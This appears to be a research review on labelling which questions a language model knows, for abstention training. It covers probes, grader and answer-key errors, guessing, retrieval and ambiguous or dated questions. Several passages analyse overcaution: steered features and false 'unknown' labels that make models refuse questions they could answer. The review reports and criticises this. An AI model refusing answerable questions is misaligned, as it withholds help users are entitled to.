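A probe shows that information is present in the model's activations, but not whether the model uses it. To test this, researchers change the activations and check whether the reply changes.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs of knowledge in a model's activations using sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. In the middle layers they found one feature that is active almost only on known names and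 another that is active almost only on unknown ones. The second is active on the misspelled name "Michael Joordan" and on "Turquoise Submarine", an invented Beatles song.

The researchers then strengthened the unknown-name feature while asking the 2-billion-parameter chat model 100 questions about unknown entities, and the model refused almost all of them. When they removed that feature's direction from the model's weights, refusals fell sharply. They had found the features in the pretrained model, so chat training had apparently connected refusal to an existing mechanism. The feature also reduces attention to the name in later parts of the network, which interferes with recalling facts about it.

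The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The intervention was also very strong, about twice the size of the activation it modified, so the near-total refusal shows what the feature can do but not how much it contributes in ordinary use. Counting refusals by stock phrases is imprecise too. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) grades responses more finely, separating refusals from claims that the entity doesn't exist. Such a claim is an error when the person is real but obscure, and abstention data shouldn't reward it.

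Recognising a name is also different from knowing the fact in question. A model can recognise LeBron James without knowing who his dentist is. If refusal depends largely on whether the name is familiar, the model will tend to guess in these cases, and labels based on name recognition would encourage that guessing.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers or abstains. They compared the model's highest score for a token that would begin an answer with its highest score for one that would begin an abstention. The sign of the difference correctly predicted whether the model would answer or abstain 97.6 percent of the time. To find the parts responsible, they attached an adjustable gate to every attention head (which moves information between tokens) and every feed-forward layer (which processes each token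 separately). They trained the gates to widen the difference between answerable and unanswerable questions, while pushing all of them first open and then shut. They counted a part as belonging to the circuit if its gate resisted the push.

In ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the circuit contained a median of 5.2 percent of the model's parts. The parts that favour answering tend to come earlier than those that favour abstaining, which often act too late or too weakly to reverse the outcome. On average, the models leaned towards answering 27 percent of the unanswerable questions, although their scores separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.81.

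The parts' roles are less separate than their names suggest. Switching off the parts that favour answering made the models answer more, changing 31.7 percent of decisions from abstaining to answering and 3.4 percent the other way. Nguyen and colleagues explain that these parts also carry most of the information that distinguishes answerable from unanswerable questions.

A small classifier that used the circuit as input reached an average AUROC of 0.864 and cut needless abstentions from 32.0 to 12.7 percent. The best competing classifier, which used ordinary activations, averaged about 0.84, so most of the improvement doesn't require finding the circuit.

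The study applies to labelling more narrowly than its subject suggests. Its unanswerable questions have no definite answer or come with a passage that lacks the necessary information, so no model could answer them. Nguyen and colleagues exclude wrong answers to answerable questions from their claims. The study is still relevant because a model can have an internal signal that a question is unanswerable and answer it anyway, which makes the model's current refusals a poor source of labels.

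### Knowledge, or topic and popularity

A probe learns whatever predicts its training labels, including their errors. Random errors do limited damage. If a fraction ε of the labels are flipped at random, the best prediction for a question with true accuracy p becomes

ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

If the grader mislabels a random 10% of answers (ε = 0.1), a question with a true accuracy of 0.9 gets a score of 0.82 and one at 0.5 stays at 0.5. The ranking of questions stays the same as long as ε is below one half. Systematic errors are worse. If a grader rejects every answer that gives a full date where the key has only a year, the probe can learn to treat date questions as unknown. Testing the probe on new questions won't reveal the problem if the same grader marks them.

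Even when answers are graded accurately, a probe can predict a model's success without detecting any knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues credit the researcher Owain Evans with the example of asking a model for a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that names numbers at random will be right about three times in four, and a probe would correctly predict this.

A probe may learn only that models tend to answer questions about film stars correctly and questions about minor painters incorrectly. That can give a respectable AUROC, but it would produce much the same labels for every model, and we label each model separately because models differ in what they know. Kapoor and colleagues found that a capable model can learn to predict whether another model's answers are right, so accurate prediction alone doesn't show that a predictor reads a model's own knowledge.

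Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, which had the same design but different pretraining data. They compared the average predictions on TriviaQA questions that only one of the two answered correctly:

| Group of questions | Model A's average prediction | Model B's average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 650 that only A answered correctly | 0.463 | 0.409 |
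| 826 that only B answered correctly | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model gives higher scores to the questions it can answer itself, so the predictions contain some information specific to the model. If they measured only general difficulty, both models would score the same group of questions higher. However, the differences are only 5.5 and 6.8 percentage points, and both averages are below 0.5 even on the questions the model got right. The predictor is least helpful on questions where the two models differ, which are the ones that need separate labels.

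Adding information to the prompt is another test, because it changes what the model can answer but not how popular the topic is. The 52-billion-parameter model gave a P(IK) of 18 percent when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and 78 percent when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho hall. Extra text alone doesn't explain the effect, since hints from other problems lowered the scores on GSM8K, although wrong hints did cause some errors in the predictions.

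Gottesman and Geva compared KEEN with a subject's popularity, measured by views of its Wikipedia page, which correlated with accuracy at only 0.25 to 0.32. Raw page views are a weak baseline because a few famous subjects dominate them. When the researchers used the logarithm of popularity instead, KEEN still did better in nearly every case, but the two were almost equal for biographies written by Vicuna 13B, at 0.66 and 0.65. A more convincing result came from fine-tuning Llama 2 on paragraphs about one subject at a time. KEEN's score for that subject rose by 0.18 and the model's accuracy by 0.16, although the subject's popularity had not changed.

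*Inside-Out* ranks answers to the same question, which removes topic from the comparison. This supports probes that read an answer, but it can't validate a probe at the end of the question, where only the question is available. Labellers could adapt a control from *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), which compares a probe with a baseline given the answer's correctness, its probability and the model's stated confidence, and separately accounts for expected accuracy over 20 samples. For a question probe, the equivalent baseline would be a classifier given the question's text and the subject's popularity but no activations. Only an improvement over that baseline would be evidence that the probe reads something from the model.

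Results are mixed on whether probe labels produce a better abstaining model. An and colleagues fine-tuned two models on TriviaQA with labels from either a single graded answer or a probe at the end of the question, and scored them on both answering and abstaining. Compared with the graded-answer labels, the probe labels raised the score from 74.4 to 75.7 for Llama-3-8B and lowered it from 75.0 to 73.3 for Qwen3-8B.

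## Where wrong labels come from

A false "known" label trains the model to answer a question it can't answer correctly, and a false "unknown" label trains it to abstain from one it can. Sampling error produces both kinds of wrong label and shrinks with more samples. Most other sources of error each produce mostly one kind, and they recur in every sample, so taking more samples doesn't remove them.

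### Checking replies against the answer key

Cheng and colleagues graded replies by whether they contained the reference answer. They justified this by citing *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), which compared this check with the researchers' hand grading of answers from five systems, including ChatGPT and Bing Chat. The two methods agreed about 90 percent of the time on TriviaQA and over 80 percent of the time on Natural Questions.

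In the large majority of disagreements, the check rejected a correct answer. On Natural Questions, it did so in 14.7 percent of all judgements and accepted a wrong answer in 1.1 percent. That means it rejected about 20 percent of the correct answers and accepted about 4 percent of the wrong ones.

Most misses occur when the model writes a correct answer differently from the key, such as "Leo Messi" for "Lionel Messi" or "September 8, 2010" for "8 September 2010". This is less common on TriviaQA because its designers released lists of aliases taken from Wikipedia. *What's in a Name?* (2021), which added aliases to three answer keys, reports the largest improvement on TriviaQA, where 93 percent of the answers are names of entities. Wrong answers can also match by accident, as when "It wasn't Lionel Messi" contains the reference answer.

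The effect of these errors depends on the labelling rule. Suppose a model always answers correctly and the check misses 20 percent of correct answers. If the misses are independent, all ten samples pass for only 11 percent of questions. If each miss happens because the model uses the same unlisted alias in all ten samples, all ten pass for 80 percent of questions. The one-in-ten rule can instead label a question "known" when the model doesn't know the answer. If a model is always wrong but each sample has an independent 4 percent chance of an accidental match, about a third of its questions get a "known" label. Errors in real samples fall somewhere between fully independent and fully correlated, since the samples share much of their wording.

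### Model judges

A language model used as a judge can recognise an alias, but its verdict depends on how its prompt defines an error. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri et al., 2026) compared seven model judges with human labels on 900 answers to questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA. The strict prompt defined a hallucination as anything the reference answer didn't support, while the factual prompt counted only contradictions and false specific claims. If the reference answer is "Paris" and the reply is "Paris, on the Seine", the reply fails under the strict prompt because the reference answer doesn't mention the river.

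The table combines their counts for the three models that wrote the answers and adds the results from Wang and colleagues. ROUGE-L is a measure of word overlap between the reply and the reference, here with its threshold tuned on human labels. All figures are percentages of the graded answers:

| Grader | Correct answers marked wrong | Wrong answers marked correct |
|---|---|---|
| String check, Natural Questions | 14.7 | 1.1 |
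| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| ROUGE-L, three datasets | 7.0 | 21.7 |
| GPT-5.4, strict prompt | 42.3 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4, factual prompt | 8.4 | 5.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, strict prompt | 9.3 | 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, factual prompt | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, strict prompt | 24.0 | 12.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, factual prompt | 2.9 | 28.9 |

With the strict prompt, GPT-5.4 rejected 76 percent of all correct answers, including 144 of the 147 from Mistral-7B. Claude Opus 4.7 applied the same prompt much more leniently, so the criterion needs to be spelled out even for a stronger judge. Harmless extra detail causes much of the error. When the researchers cut the elaborations from a set of answers, the strict prompt's false alarm rate fell from 52.9 to 23.2 percent.

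Llama-3-8B with the factual prompt has the opposite problem. It accepted 260 of 401 wrong answers, including 85 of the 134 that it had written itself. This is worrying for labelling pipelines in which a small model grades its own answers, as in Tjandra and colleagues' experiments, because an accepted wrong answer can become a training target. (Their prompt was different, so their error rate may be too.)

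The human labels here don't quite measure whether the model knows the answer, either. Valjakka and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if any specific side detail was false, whereas Wang and colleagues told graders to judge only the direct answer. If the model is asked about a director and gives the right name but the wrong year, the second rule gives the more sensible label.

Most other recent checks of model judges found lower error rates than the worst rows of the table. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge of legal answers agreed with people 88.3 percent of the time. It marked correct answers wrong in 10.8 percent of all answers and wrong answers correct in 0.9 percent. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) reports, from a small sample, that its judge was 92 percent accurate on short answers and 94 percent on long ones.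 In *Rethinking RAG in Long Videos* (2026), the judge agreed with people on 95.8 percent of judgements about video questions. Human graders sometimes disagree with each other too. On Natural Questions, a second grader matched the first about 96 percent of the time.

Judges can also misread abstentions. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and a human annotator disagreed about abstention in 16 percent of cases, and in 10 of the 16 disagreements the judge marked an abstention and the human did not. Such an error could give a cautious but correct answer an "unknown" label. A judge may also rely on its own beliefs instead of the answer key. GPT-3.5 accepted Bidhan Chandra Roy as West Bengal's first chief minister, although the key listed Prafulla Chandra Ghosh.

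*A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed papers on uncertainty in language models and found 61 that relied on automatic grading. Only 14 of them compared the grader with human judgement. The paper's own experiments suggest that this check takes little work, since 100 hand-graded answers for each combination of model and dataset were enough to tell good graders from bad ones. Exact match was one of the bad graders on TriviaQA.

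### Lucky guesses

On multiple-choice questions the grader can be perfect and many labels will still be wrong. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, report that LLaMA2-7B-Chat answered 45.6 percent of MMLU questions correctly. Suppose it knows a share k of the answers and guesses evenly among the four options otherwise. Then

k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.456,

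which gives k ≈ 0.27. The remaining correct answers, on about 18 percent of all the questions, are lucky guesses. If a single correct answer earns a "known" label, about 40 percent of the "known" labels are false.

The share of false labels would be much higher in hard subjects. By the same calculation, 78 percent of the "known" labels would be lucky guesses at 30 percent accuracy, compared with 8 percent at 80 percent accuracy.

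This model of guessing is too simple because it leaves out false beliefs, partial knowledge and uneven guessing. If the language model firmly believes a wrong option on 20 percent of the questions, it guesses on fewer, so k rises to 0.34 and the false share of "known" labels falls to 25 percent. A language model that can rule out two options will be right half the time, and whether that counts as knowing depends on the threshold rather than on any error in the label. Real models also often prefer certain letters or positions. That can leave the average accuracy unchanged, but the model then repeats the same lucky guess whenever the options appear in the same order.

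Shuffling the options between attempts prevents most of the wrong labels that come from guessing. With four options, a model that guesses at random answers all three shuffled attempts correctly only once in 64 times. Zhu and colleagues instead used the probability that the model gave to the correct option. A model that guesses evenly gives that option 0.25, so any higher threshold labels the question unknown.

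### Wording, format and language

The remaining errors in measuring the model's knowledge are mostly false "unknown" labels, given when the model has the fact but doesn't produce it in response to the question. Changing the instruction alone can change many labels. Zhu and colleagues tested LLaMA2-7B-Chat on TriviaQA with an ordinary prompt and with one that invited it to say "I don't know". Correct answers fell from 54.0 to 37.0 percent and wrong ones from 46.0 to 21.7 percent. If a labeller graded one answer per question, switching prompts would therefore change the label for at least 17 percent of the questions, and for at least 13 percent with LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. Some of the lost correct answers were presumably guesses, and for those the second prompt gives the more accurate label.

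The prompt format can also cause wrong labels. Zhu and colleagues showed the model three solved examples when they labeled TriviaQA questions, but none when they tested the trained model. Users don't normally supply solved examples, so a question can be labeled as known even though the model would answer it wrong in ordinary use.

There is less evidence on paraphrase. The labelling studies mostly use one wording per question, so they don't measure how often rewording changes the label. Simhi and colleagues came closest, but they searched for prompts that would cause a failure, so an ordinary paraphrase probably changes fewer labels than their figures suggest.

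More samples don't help with this error if they all use the same wording. With W wordings and S samples of each, the variance of the measured accuracy is

σ_b²/W + σ_s²/(WS),

where σ_b² is the variance between wordings and σ_s² is the average variance between samples of one wording. Raising S shrinks only the second term. Take a model that always answers correctly in half of the possible wordings and never in the other half. Ten samples of one wording give a measured accuracy of either 0 or 1, but one sample of each of ten wordings gives an estimate near 0.5 with a standard error of 0.16, for the same number of answers. Paraphrases do have to ask for exactly the same thing, which someone needs to check.

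Labellers also usually don't specify the language in which a label holds. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* reports that Qwen models had stronger knowledge in Chinese and LLaMA models in English, and the experiments test each family in its stronger language. A label measured in one language may therefore be wrong in the other. Calderon and colleagues also found recall failures on reversed questions, so a "known" label for a question is weak evidence that the model knows the answer to its reverse.

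### Documents in the prompt

Many deployed models answer with search results in the prompt, which can make a label wrong in either direction. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* measured labels without documents, using 16 samples and a greedy answer for each question, and then tested the models with passages added. The results for Qwen-2.5-7B, in percent, were:

| Passages in the prompt | Training | Known questions refused | Correct answers and proper refusals |
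|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 | 42.7 |
| None | R-Tuning | 10.5 | 45.7 |
| Ten irrelevant | None | 35.5 | 29.0 |
| Ten irrelevant | R-Tuning | 67.8 | 45.7 |
| One useful, nine irrelevant | None | 0 | 86.3 |
| One useful, nine irrelevant | R-Tuning | 6.6 | 83.0 |

The paper's figures imply that the untrained model, given one useful passage, correctly answered about three quarters of the questions labelled "unknown". Those labels accurately described what the model could recall from memory, but not what it could answer for a user when given a useful passage. With ten irrelevant passages, correct answers fell from 40 percent to about 11 percent of all questions, which made many "known" labels wrong too.

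The researchers also tried training with passages in the prompt. When they trained Qwen on irrelevant passages alone, with abstention as the target for unknown questions, it refused 27.0 percent of the known questions in the irrelevant-passage test, fewer than both the untrained model and R-Tuning. But when one passage was useful, it refused 23.0 percent of all questions, and its overall score dropped to 78.7 percent. It had apparently learned to abstain on unfamiliar questions even when a passage contained the answer. A developer who plans to use retrieval should measure the label with the same mix of useful and useless passages that the search system returns, and measure it again if that system changes.

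### Mistakes in the answer key

Some reference answers are wrong or aren't answers at all. Wang and colleagues found a Natural Questions item that asks in which season of *Gossip Girl* Bart Bass dies and gives an opening bracket as the reference answer. A string check would accept any reply that contains one. Another item asks when the south-west wind blows across Nigeria, and its only reference answer is "till September", so nearly every sensible reply would fail.

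The researchers removed 590 of 3,610 Natural Questions items (16 percent) and 62 of 2,000 TriviaQA items (3 percent). These percentages are not exact error rates for the two answer keys, because the removals include questions whose answers change over time, which are a separate problem, and the researchers kept reference answers that were well formed but factually wrong. The gap between the datasets still suggests that Natural Questions needs more cleaning.

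A wrong reference answer usually produces a false "unknown" label, because a model that knows the fact gives an answer that doesn't match. If the model gives the same wrong answer, the label is "known" and the training target is false. The harm is greater in methods such as R-Tuning that use the reference answer as the target, because they train the model on the error whether or not it made that error before.

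### What wrong labels teach

False "known" labels teach guessing, and false "unknown" labels teach needless refusal. A simple calculation shows how strongly each kind should push. Take a group of questions that look alike to the model, and let π be the share of them that it really knows. Let a be the share of known questions with a false "unknown" label and b the share of unknown questions with a false "known" label. The share of training targets that are answers is then

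(1 − a)π + b(1 − π).

A model that has learned this proportion and always gives the likelier kind of reply will answer when it exceeds one half, which means when

π > (½ − b) / (1 − a − b).

With correct labels, the cut-off is 0.5. The string check's error rates on Natural Questions (a = 0.20, b = 0.04) raise it to 0.61, which is equivalent to making the penalty for a wrong answer about 1.5 times the reward for a correct one. Uniform guessing among four options (a = 0, b = 0.25) lowers it to one third, equivalent to a penalty half the size of the reward. With GPT-5.4 and the strict prompt, a is 0.76, so answers could never make up more than about a quarter of the targets, and the model should learn to abstain on everything. The calculation assumes one graded answer per question and errors that the model can't predict from the question. If the grader always rejects dates, for example, the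 model can predict those errors, and it will refuse questions about dates and behave normally elsewhere.

The best experimental evidence concerns unknown questions wrongly labeled "known". *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* compares a model trained on the correct answers to all its training questions, including the unknown ones, with a model trained to answer "I don't know" to the unknown ones. The first model's accuracy on test questions fell from 43.0 percent at its best stopping point to 38.8 percent at convergence. The second answered only 55.6 percent of the test questions at convergence but got 61.8 percent of those right, the same accuracy as at its best stopping point. Of all test questions, the second model therefore got about 34 percent right and 21 percent wrong, compared with 39 and 61 percent for the first. The first model's training in effect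 changed every "unknown" label to "known", so the comparison doesn't show how much harm a few wrong labels do.

No published experiment seems to have flipped a chosen share of known/unknown labels in one direction and retrained the model while holding the number of abstentions fixed. The closest is a test in which Cheng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-chat on labels made for two other models. Needless refusals rose from 19.2 percent of all test questions to 27.7 percent with one set of borrowed labels and 36.4 percent with the other, while wrong answers fell from 6.0 percent to 3.3 and 1.7 percent. False "unknown" labels would be expected to produce this pattern. But the borrowed sets also contained many abstentions, which can teach a model to refuse more often even if the labels are correct.

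## Ambiguous questions, changing facts and contested answers

A label can be wrong even when the grader makes no mistake and the reference answer is true, because some questions have more than one defensible answer. In each of these examples, a labeller who follows the answer key marks the model wrong, labels the question unknown and trains the model to abstain:

| Question | Answer key | Model's answer | Why both are defensible |
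|---|---|---|---|
| When did *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* come out? | 16 November 2001 | 4 November 2001 | One is the cinema release, the other the London premiere |
| Who is the British monarch? | Elizabeth II | Charles III | The key dates from 2017, and Elizabeth died in 2022 |
| How many people died in the 1918 influenza pandemic? | 50 million | 17 million | Published estimates run from about 17 to 100 million |

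### How common ambiguity is

The *Harry Potter* question comes from Natural Questions. For *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) had crowdworkers search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to 14,042 questions from that dataset and write a more specific version of the question for each answer. The workers found more than one answer for 51 percent of the development questions and 56 percent of the test questions, but only 47 percent of the training questions, presumably because only one worker searched for answers to each training question.

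In a sample of 100 items, the most common cause of ambiguity was an unclear event (39 percent). For example, a question about when two *Grey's Anatomy* characters marry could refer to their informal marriage in season 5 or their legal one in season 7. Unclear names caused 23 percent, such as "Clay Matthews", which is the name of two American football players with different career totals. Workers noticed many of the ambiguities only after reading one or more Wikipedia pages.

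The estimate of "over half" may be too high for a labeller's purposes. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, count a question as ambiguous only if its valid answers can't all be true under one reading. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous because the answer is Tbilisi for the country and Atlanta for the US state. "Where is the Colosseum?" is not, because Rome, Italy and Europe are all correct. By this standard, 206 of the questions that earlier methods had flagged as ambiguous are clear. Such questions can still produce wrong labels if the answer key lists only one of the correct answers, but adding the others fixes that.

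### Uncertainty about the question and about the fact

Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, distinguish uncertainty about what a question means, which they call denotational, from uncertainty about the answer once the meaning is fixed, which they call epistemic. If d is a possible reading of question q, the probability of answer a is

P(a | q) = Σ_d P(a | d) P(d | q).

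A known/unknown label should depend only on P(a | d), but a labeller who samples answers to the original question measures the whole sum.

Their method has the model restate the question before answering it. For example, the model restates "Where does the new fallout game take place?" as "Where does the fallout 76 game take place?" and answers "Appalachia". They sampled ten such outputs from Google's PaLM model and used the share that matched its greedy answer as the confidence score. On clear questions, this score was about as good as the model's own probability for its answer (AUROC 0.830 against 0.843). On AmbigQA, it was better (0.821 against 0.731).

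This gives a better confidence score, but it doesn't separate the two kinds of uncertainty, because the matching doesn't account for which reading each answer belongs to. The researchers also tried to predict which questions annotators had called ambiguous. Their best method was right 58 percent of the time on a set where 53 percent of the questions were ambiguous.

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, do separate them. They have a language model write several clarified versions C of a question X, sample answers Y to each version, and split the entropy:

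H(Y | X) = I(Y; C | X) + E_C[H(Y | X, C)].

The left side is the entropy of all the answers pooled. The first term on the right, the mutual information, measures how much the answers differ between clarifications, and so estimates the uncertainty due to the question. The second term is the average entropy that remains after clarification, and is closer to what a labeller wants to know.

The *Harry Potter* question shows why this matters. Suppose that both readings are equally likely and the key has only the cinema date, 16 November. Four imaginary models would score as follows:

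| What the model does | Expected accuracy | Total entropy | Due to the question | Due to the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows both dates | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Knows the cinema date, and for the premiere splits evenly between 4 and 5 November | 0.5 | 1.04 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Knows neither, and picks 4 or 16 November at random for either reading | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Knows only the cinema date, and gives it for both readings | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

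The first model knows everything relevant and the third knows nothing, yet they have the same expected accuracy and the same total entropy. The ten-out-of-ten rule almost always labels both "unknown", and only the split of the total entropy distinguishes them. The fourth model gets a "known" label although it would give a false date if asked about the premiere, and none of the entropies in the table shows this gap.

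On 200 AmbigQA questions, the part of the entropy that comes from the question detected ambiguity with an AUROC of 0.717, compared with 0.549 for semantic entropy, which measures only the total. Clarifications written by people raised the AUROC to 0.898, but they came from the same annotations that determined which questions counted as ambiguous. Better models haven't helped much. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) ran the method with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *From Answers to Interpretations* and got an AUROC of 0.720.

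Nahum and colleagues object that estimates of ambiguity based on a model's answers also reflect the model's ignorance. A model that knows only one reading may give the same answer to every clarified version of a question, like the fourth model above, so the question looks clear. A model can also answer differently when only the wording has changed, which makes a clear question look ambiguous. Switching to a smaller answering model while keeping the same clarifications lowered the AUROC on AmbigQA by up to 4.2 points. They therefore group the clarifications by meaning and measure their variety without generating any answers. On AmbigQA this scored about the same as the answer-based methods (66.97 against 66.72) and used far fewer tokens. The saving is smaller for a labeller, who still has to generate answers to measure what the model knows.

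### Do models notice the second reading?

Real models often behave like the fourth one in the table. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tests this with 539 matched sets of questions. Each set has one version with a single answer, one that accepts any of several answers, and one too vague to answer without clarification. Five models almost never asked what the vague version meant. They picked a reading and answered with apparent confidence, and the uncertainty scores for these answers were lower than for wrong answers to clear questions. The label then depends on whether the answer key happens to contain the reading the model picked.

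A labeller who relies on agreement between a model's answers can mistake knowledge for guessing when a question has several valid answers. For example, a model asked to name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War can alternate between them and be right every time. *MAQA* (2024) reports that questions with several answers degrade uncertainty measures more than ambiguous questions do.

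Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity*, turned restatement into training data. They began with the questions that a model handled wrongly and had it rewrite each one more specifically. They then compared the model's average uncertainty per token over the two versions of the question:

information gain = H(original) − H(rewritten).

If a question's information gain exceeded a threshold, its training target became a request for clarification, whether or not annotators had called the question ambiguous. An equal number of questions that the model already handled correctly kept their usual targets. With these correctly handled questions held constant, choosing the clarification examples by information gain improved Llama 2 7B's score for detecting ambiguity by 3.6 to 3.8 points on four test sets, compared with choosing annotated ambiguous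 questions at random.

In this method, whether a question is ambiguous depends on the model. If a model knows of only one "national championship", a question about it is not ambiguous for that model. Similarly, *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) attributes uncertainty to ambiguity if it drops sharply after clarification. Lee and colleagues object that such definitions change with every model and update. They are right from the user's side, since the user may mean a championship the model doesn't know about. But it is hard to train that model properly to reply "Which one?", for the same reason that it is hard to train it to give a correct answer outside its knowledge. It can only learn that questions of this kind tend to need clarification.

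*Clarify When Necessary* (2023) suggests a sensible rule for combining the two measurements: the model should ask for clarification when the user's intent is unclear and it knows enough to answer once the user clarifies. By this rule, the first model in the table should ask which date the user wants, and the third should abstain.

### Facts that change

*Do LLMs Understand Ambiguity in Text?* (2024) notes that the queries in Natural Questions date from before January 2018. Min and colleagues used 1 January 2018 as a cut-off when they rewrote time-dependent questions. For example, they split "When does the new family guy season come out?" into separate questions about seasons 14, 15 and 16. Thirteen percent of their sampled items depended on time in this way. Some time-dependent questions are easier to miss, such as Cole and colleagues' example of whether the Packers or the Bears have won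 more games, which looks clear but has had different answers at different dates.

If an old answer key lists Elizabeth II as the British monarch and a newer model answers "Charles III", the question gets an "unknown" label, and the model learns to abstain on something it knows. The key can also be as old as the model's training text. A model whose training text ends in 2021 then answers "Elizabeth II", the grader accepts it, and the model learns to give an outdated answer with confidence.

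Updating the answer key fixes both labels for someone who wants to know how the model will serve users today. However, the older model now gets an "unknown" label even though it knows who reigned in 2021. The labeller needs the answer that was correct at the model's training cutoff to measure what it absorbed from its training text, and the current answer to decide whether it should answer a user. A dataset with a single undated answer per question can't support both labels.

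Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) introduced FreshQA in *FreshLLMs* and have published updated answers since. It has 600 questions, sorted into those with answers that never change, change slowly or change fast, and those that rest on a false premise. EverGreenQA, from 2025, marks whether a question's answer changes over time. A labeller could use its labels to find risky questions, but would still need dated answers to grade them.

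SituatedQA lists the period when each answer was valid, so a grader can tell an outdated answer from an invented one. Cole and colleagues tested PaLM on the dataset's time-dependent questions. Its answer was right for some listed period 35.7 percent of the time, but right for the period closest to the one it had stated only 29.1 percent of the time. Under the stricter grading, none of the confidence scores they used to choose which questions the model should answer let it answer more than 3 percent of them at 80 percent accuracy.

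Test sets of supposedly unknowable facts go out of date too. A newer model's training data may well include the 2023 papers that Yang and colleagues asked Llama 2 about.

### Contested answers

Restating the question about influenza deaths doesn't settle it. The question is clear and the event is over, but researchers estimate the total from incomplete records and get different results. A labeller has to choose a policy, and each policy gives a different training target:

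- **Abstain.** The target is "I don't know", even if the model can list the main estimates and explain why they differ.
- **Report the disagreement.** The target is something like "Estimates range from about 17 million to 100 million". This is the most informative reply, but a model that has stored only one figure would have to learn to describe a dispute it knows nothing about.
- **Follow the key.** The target is "50 million" if the model tends to say so, and an abstention otherwise. A model that has memorised one popular figure gets a "known" label, while one that spreads its answers over the published range looks ignorant.

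The same model, with the same stored facts, gets three different targets, so the target reflects what the developer wants the model to say about disputes and is no evidence of what the model knows. Testing its knowledge requires other questions, such as asking it to name the main estimates and who made them. Even if the model knows about a dispute, that doesn't determine whether a short answer should mention it.

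Developers should at least distinguish replies that admit ignorance from replies that report a dispute. If a model is trained to answer questions it got wrong with R-Tuning's stock phrase "There is much debate", it can learn to report disputes that don't exist.

It is unclear how many factual questions are contested. Min and colleagues report that annotators of the NQ-Open test set agreed only 49.2 percent of the time, but this figure can't be used to estimate how often answers are really disputed. They attribute the disagreement largely to ambiguity, and they compared answers as strings, so differences in wording also counted as disagreements.

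### What cleaner questions cost

The simplest remedy is to remove the flawed questions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Karina and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, in which every question must have a single indisputable answer that doesn't change over time. Writers had to ask "which city" instead of "where", and "what year" instead of "when". A second person answered each question independently, and the researchers kept the question only if the two answers agreed.

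These rules left 4,326 questions, compared with the nearly 79,000 that Cheng and colleagues used for training. The researchers also required that at least one of several OpenAI model responses be wrong, which makes the set hard by design. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) chose it for *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* partly because it challenges even the strongest models. That difficulty is useful in a test of refusal, but a training set also needs plenty of questions the model can answer. For *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) removed duplicates, corrected labels, reconciled conflicting sources and rebalanced the topics, which left 1,000 questions. The original set needed this further round of checking even though its questions were written under strict rules.

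Non-AmbigQA, the part of NQ-Open that annotators judged unambiguous, takes much less work to use because the annotations already exist, but it discards about half of the questions. It also inherits the annotators' oversights and their 2018 cut-off. Yang and colleagues tested their Multisample model on it after training on TriviaQA. The model abstained on 24.4 percent of the questions that the initial model had answered correctly, compared with 15.9 percent on TriviaQA. Ambiguity is unlikely to explain those refusals, so using unambiguous questions doesn't by itself prevent over-caution.

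Adding dates to questions keeps more of the data, since the answer to a question like "Who was the British monarch on 1 January 2018?" never changes. But users rarely include dates, and training on dated questions gives a model no practice in judging whether an undated question has a newer answer than the one it has stored.

With answer sets, ambiguous questions stay in the dataset and any valid answer counts as correct. The first model in the *Harry Potter* table then has an expected accuracy of 1, as it should. The third model does too, although it was guessing between two dates, because both dates are now correct. Answer sets also take a lot of work to build. Min and colleagues used two annotators and a validator for each development and test question, and the annotators often found different answers.

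Separating the two kinds of uncertainty avoids some of that work but needs more computation. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) uses five clarifications per question and ten answers to each, so a single model writes 50 answers per question, compared with ten for an ordinary labeller. Cheng and colleagues' training questions would require almost four million answers. Separating the uncertainties doesn't eliminate human annotation either. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that knowing whether a question is ambiguous helps to predict errors, but its trained models need examples that people have labelled for ambiguity.

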